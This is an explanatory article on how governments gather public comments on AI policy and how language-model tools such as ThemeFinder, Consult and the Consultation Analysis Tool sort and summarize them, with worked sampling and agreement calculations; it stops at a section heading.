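# Using language models to gather and summarize public input on AI policy

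## How governments ask the public about AI policy

A public consultation is a formal request by a government for the views of people and organizations outside it. A public comment is a written reply to such a request, usually called a response when the government asks set questions. Governments have consulted often on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and a single request can now draw more than ten thousand comments, most of them free text. Some officials use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort the comments by topic and help write a summary. Researchers have also tried using the models to help people put their views into words.

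Public consultation for the White House's AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 comments. In February 2025, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited "all interested parties" to propose priorities for federal AI policy. Replies could cover any AI topic, from computer chips to export controls, and each person or organization could send one of up to 15 pages. Officials removed duplicates and off-topic submissions and published the remaining 10,068 on NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* page (NITRD is the federal office that coordinates computing research). The vast majority came from individuals and about 755 from organizations, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals. At ten minutes a comment, one person would need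 most of a working year to read them all.

### Ways of asking

The loosest form of consultation is the request for information, in which an agency publishes questions, sets a deadline and takes whatever arrives. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes when agencies use it in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018). Agencies generally issue a request for information while they are still deciding whether to act and, if so, what general approach to take. Once an agency has one or more tentative options, it can publish an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking" and ask which option to propose. Some US agencies call a request for information a "notice of inquiry", and the British counterpart is a "call for evidence". The campaign group Privacy International answered a British call on data regulation and AI in September 2026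 with *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking, the default US procedure for making a regulation with the force of law, is much more formal. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days. After reviewing them, it changes the proposal if it sees fit and publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's purpose and its responses to the comments. Because the proposal is a definite text, commenters can object to a particular clause. US states have similar procedures. In October 2026, business groups asked Colorado's attorney general to revisit his proposed rules on AI in consequential decisions and in chatbots, partly because they wanted more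 time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

A government can also send everyone the same questionnaire. Canada did this from July to September 2026 with an anonymous survey on AI transparency, described in *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) by ISED, the federal innovation department. The survey covered five areas, including the labelling of AI-generated content and the tracking of serious incidents. Set questions make replies easier to compare but limit what people can raise. ISED also accepted free-form comments by email.

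In all of these, anyone may reply, but most people don't. For opinion polls and citizens' panels, the organizer picks the participants. A pollster draws a sample meant to mirror the population and asks each person the same short questions. A citizens' panel is smaller, often a few dozen people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss the issue over several days and make recommendations. A poll can estimate what share of the public holds a view, but it rarely turns up an argument that the pollster had not thought of. Open consultations exist largely to find such arguments.

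### Why the request for information dominates

US federal agencies have consulted on AI mostly through requests for information and similar notices. By July 2023, these included requests on the national AI research plan, AI accountability and a shared national research facility, according to the Computing Community Consortium, a body of US computing researchers (CCC, 2023). In August 2023, the US Copyright Office issued a notice of inquiry that drew 10,371 comments, according to IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025). Two more requests followed the one on the Action Plan, one in September 2025 on federal rules that hinder AI and one in December 2025 from the health department on AI in clinical care. Some requests are technical and draw few comments. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted just over 80 substantive comments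 on a National Institute of Standards and Technology request about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The choice matters because a request for information usually carries no duty to reply. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency must respond to "significant" comments, according to the 2021 edition of the same Congressional Research Service overview, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency made arbitrarily. A plan or strategy is not a rule, so these requirements usually do not apply to it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) stated in its September 2025 *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that it "will not respond to individual submissions". In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the health department promised to consider every comment that arrived on time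 but said it could not answer them individually. ACUS advises agencies to explain how such comments influenced any rule they later propose, but this advice is not binding and does not apply when no rule follows.

For most AI consultations, the summary is the public's main evidence that anyone read and understood what they wrote. Sometimes there is no summary, only a folder of comments.

### What a summary is for

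A summary of comments can do three jobs, and people who argue about whether a summary is good often have different ones in mind.

One job of a summary is to list the arguments in the comments. An agency mostly wants to learn things it doesn't know, such as that a definition would accidentally cover spreadsheets or that a deadline is impossible for hospitals. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) treat comments as a source of evidence. They gathered 2,664 comments on 40 potential US regulations and extracted the formal citations and informal references in them. A sound argument belongs on the list even if only one engineer makes it. Points made by only one or two people are also common. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on US rules, found that provisions that drew any comments drew 7.8 on average, but a median of only two. A summary that kept only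 points made in at least three comments could therefore omit half of those provisions.

A summary should also show who holds each view. *DOCKET* used a language model to label commenters by type and found that their concerns differed widely. Industry comments put 63% of their focus on economic questions, and law firms put 67% on legal and constitutional ones. The largest share reported for labor unions was safety, at 39%, while individuals' comments were spread across every category. A summary that says only "commenters worried about cost" hides the fact that most of the concern came from one group. An official would want to know that, because a warning about cost from the firms that would pay carries different weight from the same warning by their customers.

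Some summaries of public input include counts, and others avoid them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes a few. Its working group published a draft, received over 60 submissions and reported that academia, industry and civil society had each sent at least a quarter of them. The group then summarized the feedback without naming individuals and explained how it had used that feedback in the final report. Such an explanation is uncommon and useful, because it lets commenters check whether their objections made any difference.

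### Why a count of comments is not a vote

Because people choose whether to respond, those who feel strongly, have money at stake or belong to an organization that told them about the deadline are far more likely to write than people with a mild opinion.

An invented case shows how large the distortion can be. Take a country with a million adults, of whom 10% oppose an AI bill and 90% mildly favour it. Suppose that one opponent in 100 sends a comment, and one supporter in 10,000. The government receives 1,000 comments against and 90 in favour. About 92% of the comments oppose a bill that 90% of the public likes. In general, if a share *p* of the public is opposed, and opponents and supporters comment at rates *a* and *b*, the opposed share of the comments is

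*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

To estimate *p* from the comments, an analyst needs the ratio of *a* to *b*, but the comments contain no information about that ratio. More comments wouldn't help, because a country ten times as large would send ten times as many with the same 92% opposed.

Pollsters partly correct unbalanced samples by weighting. If too few young people answer, each young person's answer counts for more. Consultations seldom collect the personal details needed to do this. For example, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that only 3,146 of more than 11,300 participants in Canada's 2025 consultation gave an age group. US agencies have a legal reason not to require such details. According to the health department's notice, a general request for comments is exempt from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which regulates government surveys, as long as nobody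 has to supply personal details beyond identifying themselves. Weighting by age would still not correct for strength of feeling, which is probably the larger problem.

US officials tell commenters much the same thing. The *Commenter's Checklist* from Regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, says that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, adds that the laws on regulatory decisions generally do not call for agencies to weigh public opinion, or even allow them to.

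People read counts of consultation responses as votes. In *Only 3% back government's AI copyright proposal in major setback for ministers*, Nichol reported that 95% of more than 10,000 respondents to the British government's consultation on AI and copyright wanted either stronger copyright with licensing in all cases or no change to the law. Elton John and Dua Lipa had led a campaign on the issue. The figures are good evidence that the proposal had many determined opponents, but weak evidence of British public opinion. Governments also read counts this way when the numbers suit them. In a White House press release, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, took the "huge volume" of Action Plan comments as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. Even if every comment came from a different adult, fewer than one American adult in 20,000 commented.

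Even the total number of comments can be uncertain. The Federal Register's page for the health department's request shows 7,330 comments received, but the law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *HHS Asks the Public*, put the number at nearly 500 by the close of the comment period. Most likely, the first figure covers comments received and the second covers comments posted, since agencies review submissions before releasing them.

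### Sorting one comment

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. That training lets it summarize and classify text, and it can also produce fluent statements that are false. The instruction a user gives it is a prompt. Suppose a government asks for views on a bill that would require labels on AI-written text and a yearly audit of companies that sell it, and receives this invented comment:

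> I run a two-person translation business. Yes, make companies label AI text, because my clients should know what they are paying for. But the yearly audit would cost me a month's income, so small firms should be exempt.

A comment's stance is whether it supports or opposes the proposal. This comment supports it with a condition, which will be lost if the analyst allows only "support" and "oppose". A theme is a short label for a point that several comments make. This comment has three: "customers' right to know", "cost of compliance" and "exemption for small firms". The analyst takes these labels from a theme list (social researchers call it a codebook), which covers the whole body of comments. If the list has no entry for small firms, the translator's one concrete request will be missing from the results, however accurately the model applies the other themes.

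Theme mapping means deciding which themes each comment expresses. A comment can express several themes, so a theme's share can be calculated as a percentage of comments or of mentions. If 100 comments contain 250 mentions of themes, and 50 of the comments mention cost, then cost appears in 50% of comments but makes up 20% of mentions. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know which one is in use can be badly misled. *Ready for What?* (2026), a study of preparedness for AI and robotics, uses percentages of mentions and cautions that optional free-text replies do not give estimates for a whole population.

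A pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw comments into a finished summary. In a typical pipeline, software removes duplicates, a language model suggests themes, officials edit the list, the model matches each comment to the themes, staff check a sample, and someone writes the report. An error at any step carries into later steps.

### Representation, manipulation and accountability

Any such pipeline should first of all produce a result that represents the people consulted. It can fail in two ways, which need largely different remedies.

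Calls for comment may draw replies from the wrong people. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) warns that a notice in the Federal Register may reach only people who were already likely to take part. Short deadlines favour people with time and resources, as the Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa argued about her government's 30-day "sprint" in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. The way a government asks has a large effect on who replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares who answered calls for comment on AI in three countries. Individuals made up 36% of respondents in Australia and about 74% in a second country. In the third, only one individual replied, 1.4% of the total. The paper attributes the differences to outreach, the design of the consultation and local worries about AI.

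Even when the right people reply, a summary may misrepresent them. It can leave out an argument, blur two groups together or present a minority view as what "respondents" think. The Canadian government's AI-assisted summary, for example, described respondents as strongly emphasizing the need for AI talent, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that it was unclear who held that belief, or how many people did.

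A language model that sorts comments can affect only the second failure, because even a perfect summary of a lopsided set of comments is lopsided. A researcher can test a summary by rereading the comments, but finding out who is missing takes outside information, such as a poll or a list of the groups the policy would affect.

Another worry is manipulation, since commenters may not be who they claim to be, or may not exist. US law neither requires commenters to identify themselves nor obliges agencies to check who they are, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In an example from outside AI policy, Bowthorpe (2026) reported in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* that the British health department classed 77% of almost 120,000 replies to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as the work of bots and excluded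 them. Large numbers of fake comments do more harm to a summary that counts comments than to one that lists arguments, unless the fakes contain invented evidence or cause the real comments to be missed.

Officials must be able to account for how they handle public comments. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If a civil servant reads the translator's comment and rejects the exemption, the translator can at least ask that person why. If a model read the comment, an official still has to be able to find it, see which themes the model assigned to it and explain what happened to the request. This requires traceability, the ability to follow a statement in a summary back to the comments it is based on. Developers have to build it into the pipeline.

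## How officials and researchers have analysed public comments

Officials could trace a point in a summary back to its author long before they had language models, because they numbered each comment they received. *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine for US environmental reviews, the studies that agencies carry out before approving something like a transmission line across public land. Staff number each letter, email or meeting transcript and record who sent it and when. Someone then marks each passage that makes a distinct point and gives it a subject heading, such as "hydrology" or "waste management", and its own number, linked to that of the full document. A hydrologist can then read everything people wrote about water without reading the rest, and can still find the full document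 when a passage makes no sense alone.

Those headings exist before the first letter arrives because the agency knows roughly which subjects an environmental review has to cover. There are no preset headings for an open question about what federal AI policy should be, so analysts have to build a list of themes from the comments.

### Sorting comments by hand

The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual method, which comes from social research. Researchers read a sample of responses and attach a short label to each meaningful passage. They group the labels into broader themes and debate the wording until the list fits what people wrote. Some keep reading until new responses add no new themes, a point known as saturation.

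The arguing matters because one reader of the translator's comment might label the complaint about audits "audit costs", while another might choose "burden on small firms". They have to decide whether these are one theme or two before they can count anything, and then write down the decision so that the next reader applies it the same way.

Next, the researchers check that different readers sort responses the same way. For one question in a national call for ideas on transport, researchers at the department drew up a list of themes from 50 responses. They then sorted another 50 independently, discussing any new themes and adding them to the list. They agreed well enough that one person sorted the rest of the 200 responses alone.

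Raw agreement is a poor test of this. Most comments don't mention most themes, and readers agree about those without trying. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers check 100 comments for the theme "exemption for small firms". Each finds it in nine comments, but only six of the nine are the same, so they agree on 94 of the 100. Two readers who each ticked nine comments at random would agree on about 84, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, even though each reader here missed a third of the comments the other found.

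The transport researchers scored 0.77. On eight other questions in the same evaluation, three trained crowd workers sorted every response, and their kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, although raw agreement stayed around 90%. Longer lists seem to lower agreement. A 2024 study by Kirsten and colleagues, which the department cites, found kappas between 0.63 and 0.97 for human researchers, with lower scores on complex material that needed a longer list.

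For two further questions, the transport researchers saved time by having one person sort all the responses to a question and the other review a tenth of the work. Agreement rose to 0.99. The questions may have been easier, but people also tend to accept a colleague's answer when they see it first, so the 0.99 is weak evidence that the two would have sorted the responses alike independently.

All these figures measure only how consistently people apply an existing list. The department found no study among those it reviewed in which separate human teams built their own lists from the same responses and compared them.

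Once the readers have sorted the responses, they count the themes and write up the results. The department's internal guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, because people choose whether to respond and readers make mistakes. Analysts also return to the responses for quotations.

The department estimates that turning free text into sorted data typically uses over half of a consultation's budget and can take months. US agencies sometimes hire contractors, such as the research organization NORC, which categorized and synthesized comments on yearly health insurance rules, according to its *ACA Public Comment Review and Management (2024 & 2025)*. Some estimates of the labour involved deserve suspicion. Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a contractor's paper in favour of automation, reports about 1,700 unique submissions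 on a drinking-water rule, "each requiring weeks" of work, which would total about 65 years of labour at two weeks each.

### How many comments to read first

The theme list starts from a sample, and a small sample will miss uncommon themes. If a share *p* of comments express a theme, the chance that *n* randomly drawn comments all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the theme at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

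*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives 149 comments for a theme in 2% of comments and 598 for a theme in 0.5%. Three divided by *p* is a handy approximation.

| Share of comments with the theme | Chance of appearing in 100 | Chance of appearing in 200 | Comments needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 98% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 598 |

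The Department for Transport's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses, which is large enough to capture common themes but can easily miss rare ones. A theme raised in 0.5% of the 10,068 published comments on the AI Action Plan, for example, would appear in about 50 of them, and a sample of 100 would more likely than not include none of those 50.

Finding every theme takes more comments than finding a particular one. If 15 themes each appear in 5% of comments, independently of one another, an analyst needs 111 comments for a 95% chance of seeing them all. The department reached a similar figure by simulating 200,000 reviews of imaginary consultations. Its calculator recommends 120 comments for a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. The number needed depends heavily on how common the themes are. If each appeared in only 2%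 of comments, the analyst would need 282.

Seeing a theme once may not be enough, because a reader can easily mistake a single mention for a stray remark. To see a theme that appears in 2% of comments at least twice, with the same 95% confidence, a reader needs 236 comments. The formula holds only for random draws, so the first 200 comments to arrive are a bad sample if a campaign sent its members a link that morning.

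Analysts who sort comments by hand are partly protected against missing themes, because they read the remaining comments and can add a theme when they find one. Somebody must then recheck the comments already sorted, since a theme first noticed in comment 3,000 may also appear in comment 12.

### What older software could do

Near-duplicate detection saves the most reading when a campaign has supplied the text. A common method breaks each comment into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs the two comments share by the total number of distinct runs across them. A form letter of 100 words has 96 runs. If a sender changes one word in the middle, the similarity score between the two versions is 0.90. If a sender keeps the letter and adds 50 words about a disabled son, the score is 0.66.

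The analyst has to choose a cut-off. At 0.8, the software groups the first pair and leaves the second for a person to read. At 0.6, it groups both, and anyone who reads only one copy from each group will probably miss the part about the son. The method fails when letters are thoroughly reworded, because two letters can make identical arguments without sharing five words in a row.

Keyword search has a related weakness. A search for "small business" would not find the translator's comment, which mentions "small firms" and a "two-person translation business". A search for "exempt" would find it, but would also return every comment arguing that nobody should be exempt. Search works well for answering a specific question, such as whether any hospital mentioned the deadline, but analysts can't use it to look for arguments they haven't thought of.

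Topic models find groupings without a list of search terms. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The chance of meeting a word *w* in a comment *d* is

P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(*w* | topic *k*) × P(topic *k* | *d*).

The software adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the words in the comments. One topic might give high probability to "audit", "cost" and "compliance". A person then has to name the topic by reading those words and some sample comments. British health officials used representative quotations to name topics in the smoking and vaping consultation.

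Basic LDA ignores word order, so it treats "labels yes, audits no" and "audits yes, labels no" as identical comments. Newer methods avoid this by turning each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, and the methods group these passages into clusters.

The Department for Transport tested three methods of this kind, along with LDA, after a language model had split each response into separate points. The best, a clustering method called k-means, found 81% of the themes on a human-made list (its recall), while LDA found 62%. The department chose a method built on language models alone, partly because its recall was more consistent.

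Other software learned categories from examples. *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing* describes an early tool at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Users could define categories and supply sample documents, or let the software create categories itself. HHS reported that the tool could save one pilot agency millions of dollars. But staff might have to prepare new samples for the next rule, because examples about hospital payments are little help in sorting comments on quarantine.

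### Research on US comments

Researchers have used both hand sorting and software to study whether public comments change rules. Najera, Moon and colleagues write in *When Models Disagree* (2026) that agencies routinely adjust proposed rules in response to the tone and substance of comments. They cite Susan Webb Yackee's *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006), on interest groups' comments, and a 2014 paper by Kirilenko, Mankad and Michailidis, who used an algorithm called RegRank to test whether financial regulators listen to the public. Such studies have trouble separating a comment's influence from that of private lobbying by the same group. If comments do influence rules, errors in sorting them can also affect the rules.

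In a 2018 study, Haynes-Maslow and colleagues analysed by hand comments on a federal rule about the food that shops must stock if they accept food benefits. According to Najera and colleagues, three researchers built a list of positions and arguments from 303 comments chosen at random from 1,260. That sample was just large enough to give a theme found in 1% of comments a 95% chance of appearing. The published study did not identify the 303 comments, so later researchers could not check the original labels comment by comment, and Najera and colleagues had to label 150 comments themselves.

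More recent projects, including *DOCKET* and the work of Tran and colleagues on citations, cover many rules at once. Few individual rules draw so many comments that they need software. Participants at a 2023 meeting recalled that only a tiny number of rulemakings in the mid-2010s drew more than 10,000 comments, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's summary, *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* (2024).

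### Language models in US agencies

HHS tried a language model on comments about a proposed rule for Head Start, the federal early-education programme for children from low-income families. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an entry in the department's AI inventory, policy experts chose most of the topics. The model then tagged segments of comments by topic, sentiment and intent, such as asking a question or making a suggestion, and drafted a summary for each topic. Staff reviewed the comments topic by topic and revised the summaries.

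HHS retired the tool in February 2024 and published the final rule, *Supporting the Head Start Workforce and Consistent Quality Programming*, that August. The inventory entry gives no accuracy figures, but the division of labour it describes was sensible because the experts who chose the topics knew which parts of the rule they would have to defend.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, has built two tools, one of which groups similar comments so that staff can read them together. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* states that staff still review every comment by hand afterwards. This protects against omissions, but it means the tool saves only the time that staff gain from reading related comments together.

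The other CDC tool identifies stance. The agency began with topic modelling and sentiment analysis of comments on a July 2023 proposal about foreign quarantine. Sentiment is a poor guide to stance because an angry comment about lax quarantine may strongly support a stricter rule. The team considered training a classifier on hand-labelled comments but thought it might not work for rules that raised different arguments, according to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. A general language model doesn't need to be retrained for each rule. The same entry lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as "missing or not available".

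Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the stance tool was in use by August 2026. It labels each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral. None of these labels fits conditional support like the translator's.

In early tests, Parker and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, to divide a letter of under three pages into passages and assign each a subject. The results closely matched the human version. On a similar document, all six models failed, returning email headers, contact details and a digital signature instead of the writer's points. The researchers suspected that the clutter around the text had interfered with the system that fed it to the models.

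They also fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples) to decide whether a sentence was a substantive comment. It correctly labelled 91% of the substantive comments but only 17% of the other sentences. Its F1 score for comments, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses comments or wrongly labels other sentences as comments, was 0.70. The published scores imply that about 55% of the sentences were comments, so a program that labelled every sentence a comment would also have scored about 0.70. Letting too much through is safer than missing comments, since a person can discard the extra sentences, but it saves hardly any reading. These models are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

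Lee reported that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect sentiment. Its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, told a conference that the department receives tens of thousands of comments on complicated rules and must digest them quickly, according to CDO Magazine. Undark (2026) reported that the department had also used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. If the department uses AI both to draft a rule and to sort the objections to it, staff could miss a problem at both stages.

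### What the inventories reveal

Much of this is public because Congress in 2022 required agencies to list their uses of AI. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). These uses range from medical research to office software, so the growth doesn't show how many agencies read comments with AI.

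The inventories also have gaps. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some widely used applications once, even if many offices have them, so an official's use of a general chatbot to process comments might not be listed separately. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. A student advocacy group has sued for records on the Education Department's apparent use of AI to review and answer comments, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rulemaking.

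### The work that stays with staff

People who use the HHS tools still choose topics, read comments and revise drafts. Participants at the 2023 meeting discussed making this division of work explicit, with software categorizing and summarizing comments while people judge their substance. These tasks are not fully separate, because if the software files an argument under the wrong topic or leaves it out of a summary, the person who is supposed to judge it may never see it.

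In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) points out that summaries of large numbers of comments are hard to check. A lawyer can check a model's reading of a single court case by reading the case, but to check that a summary of thousands of comments omits nothing important, staff may have to repeat the whole review, which removes the reason for using the model. He suggests testing models on past rulemakings by comparing their summaries with the agency's own analysis, or checking new summaries against a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant.

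The second test is probably better because agencies publish their responses to comments with the final rule, so a model's training data may include the official analysis of an old rule. A fresh sample avoids that problem, but it may need to be large. If a model overlooks 2% of significant comments, staff need to check 149 such comments for a 95% chance of catching at least one omission.

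## How a language model turns comments into themes and counts

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Two of its tools sort every comment before anyone writes a summary, so an official who doubts a statement in the final report can look up the comments behind it. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built Consult. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, and has used it on about 200,000 responses.

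Consult's language-model steps are in a separate package called ThemeFinder, whose code anyone can read and run. The package's description, Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, advises against using it for critical work yet. Departments that want Consult have to join a waitlist, and the government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), lists a full rollout as planned for 2027.

Both tools follow the typical pipeline, in which officials edit the model's list of themes before a model applies it.

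### Preparing the comments

ThemeFinder processes one consultation question at a time. Its input is a table with two columns, an identification number and the text of each answer. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record that the UK's science and technology department published in May 2025, states that staff format the data but do not change the text. The number stays attached to the answer through every later step, so results can be traced back to individual answers.

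Somebody still has to decide which comments to include in the analysis. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA's AI RFC* gives a rare full account of such decisions. Imbue, an AI company, used language models to analyze comments that individuals submitted in response to a 2023 US request about AI accountability. It excluded three comments that were not in English, 14 duplicates, two that contained only images, 30 shorter than 75 characters and 15 longer than 20,000, leaving 1,198. Each rule has a practical reason, but the upper limit on length removes some of the most detailed comments. Imbue's staff read the excluded comments to make sure that leaving them out did not substantially change the conclusions. This check was easy with 64 comments but would be much harder with 5,000, which is about the same share of 100,000 comments.

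Analysts also have to decide how to handle responses from organized campaigns. In a consultation on disability benefits, the Incubator for AI sorted answers collected by a campaign website separately from the rest, according to its *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Combining them would have let one campaign raise the totals for every theme it mentioned.

When a consultation asks set questions, the form has already split each person's views by subject. A 15-page letter about AI policy in general has to be cut into passages to get the same split, and a cut can separate a condition from what it qualifies. If software splits the translator's comment by sentence, the unreserved support for labels is in one passage and the objection to audits is in another, and neither passage shows that one person supports the bill with an exemption. Keeping the comment whole avoids this, but a model that reads a long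 letter in one go may miss some points.

### Proposing themes

The Incubator first tried BERTopic, a topic model that clusters similar passages. According to DSIT's record, users found the topics hard to understand, and BERTopic could not easily assign several topics to one response or take account of what the consultation was about. A language model can do both. In the version of Consult that the record describes, the model first rewrites each question to include background from the consultation document, because a question like "Do you agree with proposal 4?" means little on its own.

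ThemeFinder then sends the model 50 comments at a time and asks for their themes, so 10,000 comments make 200 batches. If 1% of comments raise a point and the batches are random, about 40% of batches will contain it, and in roughly three-quarters of those, only one comment will mention it. A model looking for common themes could easily miss a single mention. It would have about 80 chances to detect this point, but at most three to detect a point that only three people make.

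The way software fills the batches therefore matters. In the 2025 version of Consult, the model labelled each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, and the software used those labels to group responses into batches. This helps the smaller side. In the invented country, where people sent 1,000 comments against an AI bill and 90 in favour, a random batch of 50 would contain about four supporters. If the software grouped comments by stance, the supporters would nearly fill two batches, and an argument that nine of them made would look common.

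That step is no longer part of the main pipeline in Incubator for AI's *API reference*, the package's technical documentation, although users can still group responses by a column they choose. The package's description page still lists the step. Finding out how Consult sorted the responses to a particular consultation therefore requires the tool's version number as well as its name.

The Consultation Analysis Tool goes over the same comments several times. The Department for Transport calls each pass an "analyst", though each is a separate set of requests to a model. Software shuffles the comments before each pass because language models can read some parts of a prompt less reliably than others, especially the middle of a long one. Shuffling also changes which comments are batched together, so a point that appears once in one batch may appear twice in another. The drawback is that this process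 produces many overlapping themes.

Both tools then have a model merge the duplicates. ThemeFinder gives the model up to 75 themes at a time, shuffles the results and repeats the process while more than 30 remain, then merges once more. Merging is probably the step most likely to lose a specific request. "Exemption for small firms" can become part of "cost of compliance", which can become part of "burdens on business". The final label still fits the translator's comment, but readers can't tell from it what the translator asked for.

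*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how much the final themes depend on the instructions for merging them. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, researchers at Cambridge, ran 63 United Nations policy documents on AI through several methods. A script that sent each document to a model separately produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine in two further passes, using criteria they wrote themselves. On the same documents, a workflow in which experts built themes from a chatbot's labels gave 12, and a topic model gave 14. Public comments tend to be shorter and messier than these official documents, but they involve the same choice about how to merge themes. Leam calls writing the merging criteria a form of authorship, because whoever does it decides which themes exist.

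Finally, ThemeFinder has the model reword the themes in a standard form. DSIT says this step removes language that takes a side, so "audits cost too much" might become "cost of audits". Neutral labels keep one side's phrasing from becoming the official name of an issue. But they also group people who think audits cost too much with people who think they are cheap, so officials need a separate record of stance to learn much from a count for "cost of audits".

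### Looking for rare themes

Merging favours points that many people make, so the Consultation Analysis Tool also prompts the model for "golden insights", its developers' term for themes that perhaps only a few people mention but that could matter a great deal to the policy. The developers' report gives no numerical cut-off for these. The model's output determines which rare points reach officials, who can then reword or drop them.

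The resulting lists can be long. For a consultation on booking driving tests, which drew about 25,600 responses per question, the approved lists averaged 16 main themes and 64 golden insights per question. Some officials asked for clearer guidance on how themes and insights differed.

Officials can judge the rare points on the list, but they are unlikely to notice one that the model missed. The department's calculator recommends reading 120 responses in a typical case, but officials would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a point that one commenter in 1,000 makes. A better check would be to add a few invented comments with unusual but important arguments to a copy of the real ones and see whether the tool reports them.

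After sorting the comments, ThemeFinder has the model flag those that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. An official can then see a warning from a lone engineer even if it fits no theme, provided that the engineer wrote it up in detail. The model would probably not flag a two-line comment, even if it raised a strong objection.

The package also has an optional function that groups themes into a hierarchy and, by default, returns only those above a 10% threshold. That default may suit a one-page overview, but it is a poor setting for a consultation meant to find arguments the government had not thought of, and a user could leave it on without noticing.

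### Letting officials change the list

In the first trial of Consult on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures in Scotland, officials received a short list of themes for each question, a longer list from before the final merge, and some example responses. They discussed changes as a group, an engineer updated the list, and they repeated this until everyone agreed. Makinson and colleagues found that three examples were too few for the officials to judge a theme, so the team raised the number to ten.

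The officials knew which decisions the analysis had to inform, information the model did not have. They split a theme about all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each characteristic. They also found the work exhausting, partly because they could not edit the list of themes after signing it off and felt it had to be perfect.

Example responses can show that a theme is badly named, but they are unlikely to show that one is missing, because software picks them to illustrate themes already on the list. The Department for Transport has officials read a random sample of responses alongside the list, which can reveal a missing theme if it is common enough. Reading the sample takes one to five hours per 100 responses. Using both examples and a random sample would be better than using either alone.

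Officials can also introduce errors, because the department's process lets them remove themes they consider unimportant to the policy. An official who removes "exemption for small firms" because ministers have already ruled it out makes a political decision in what looks like a technical step. The department requires a written justification for each theme on the final list. Commenters could see such decisions if the department also recorded the reason for every deletion and published the deleted themes.

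### Matching each comment to the list

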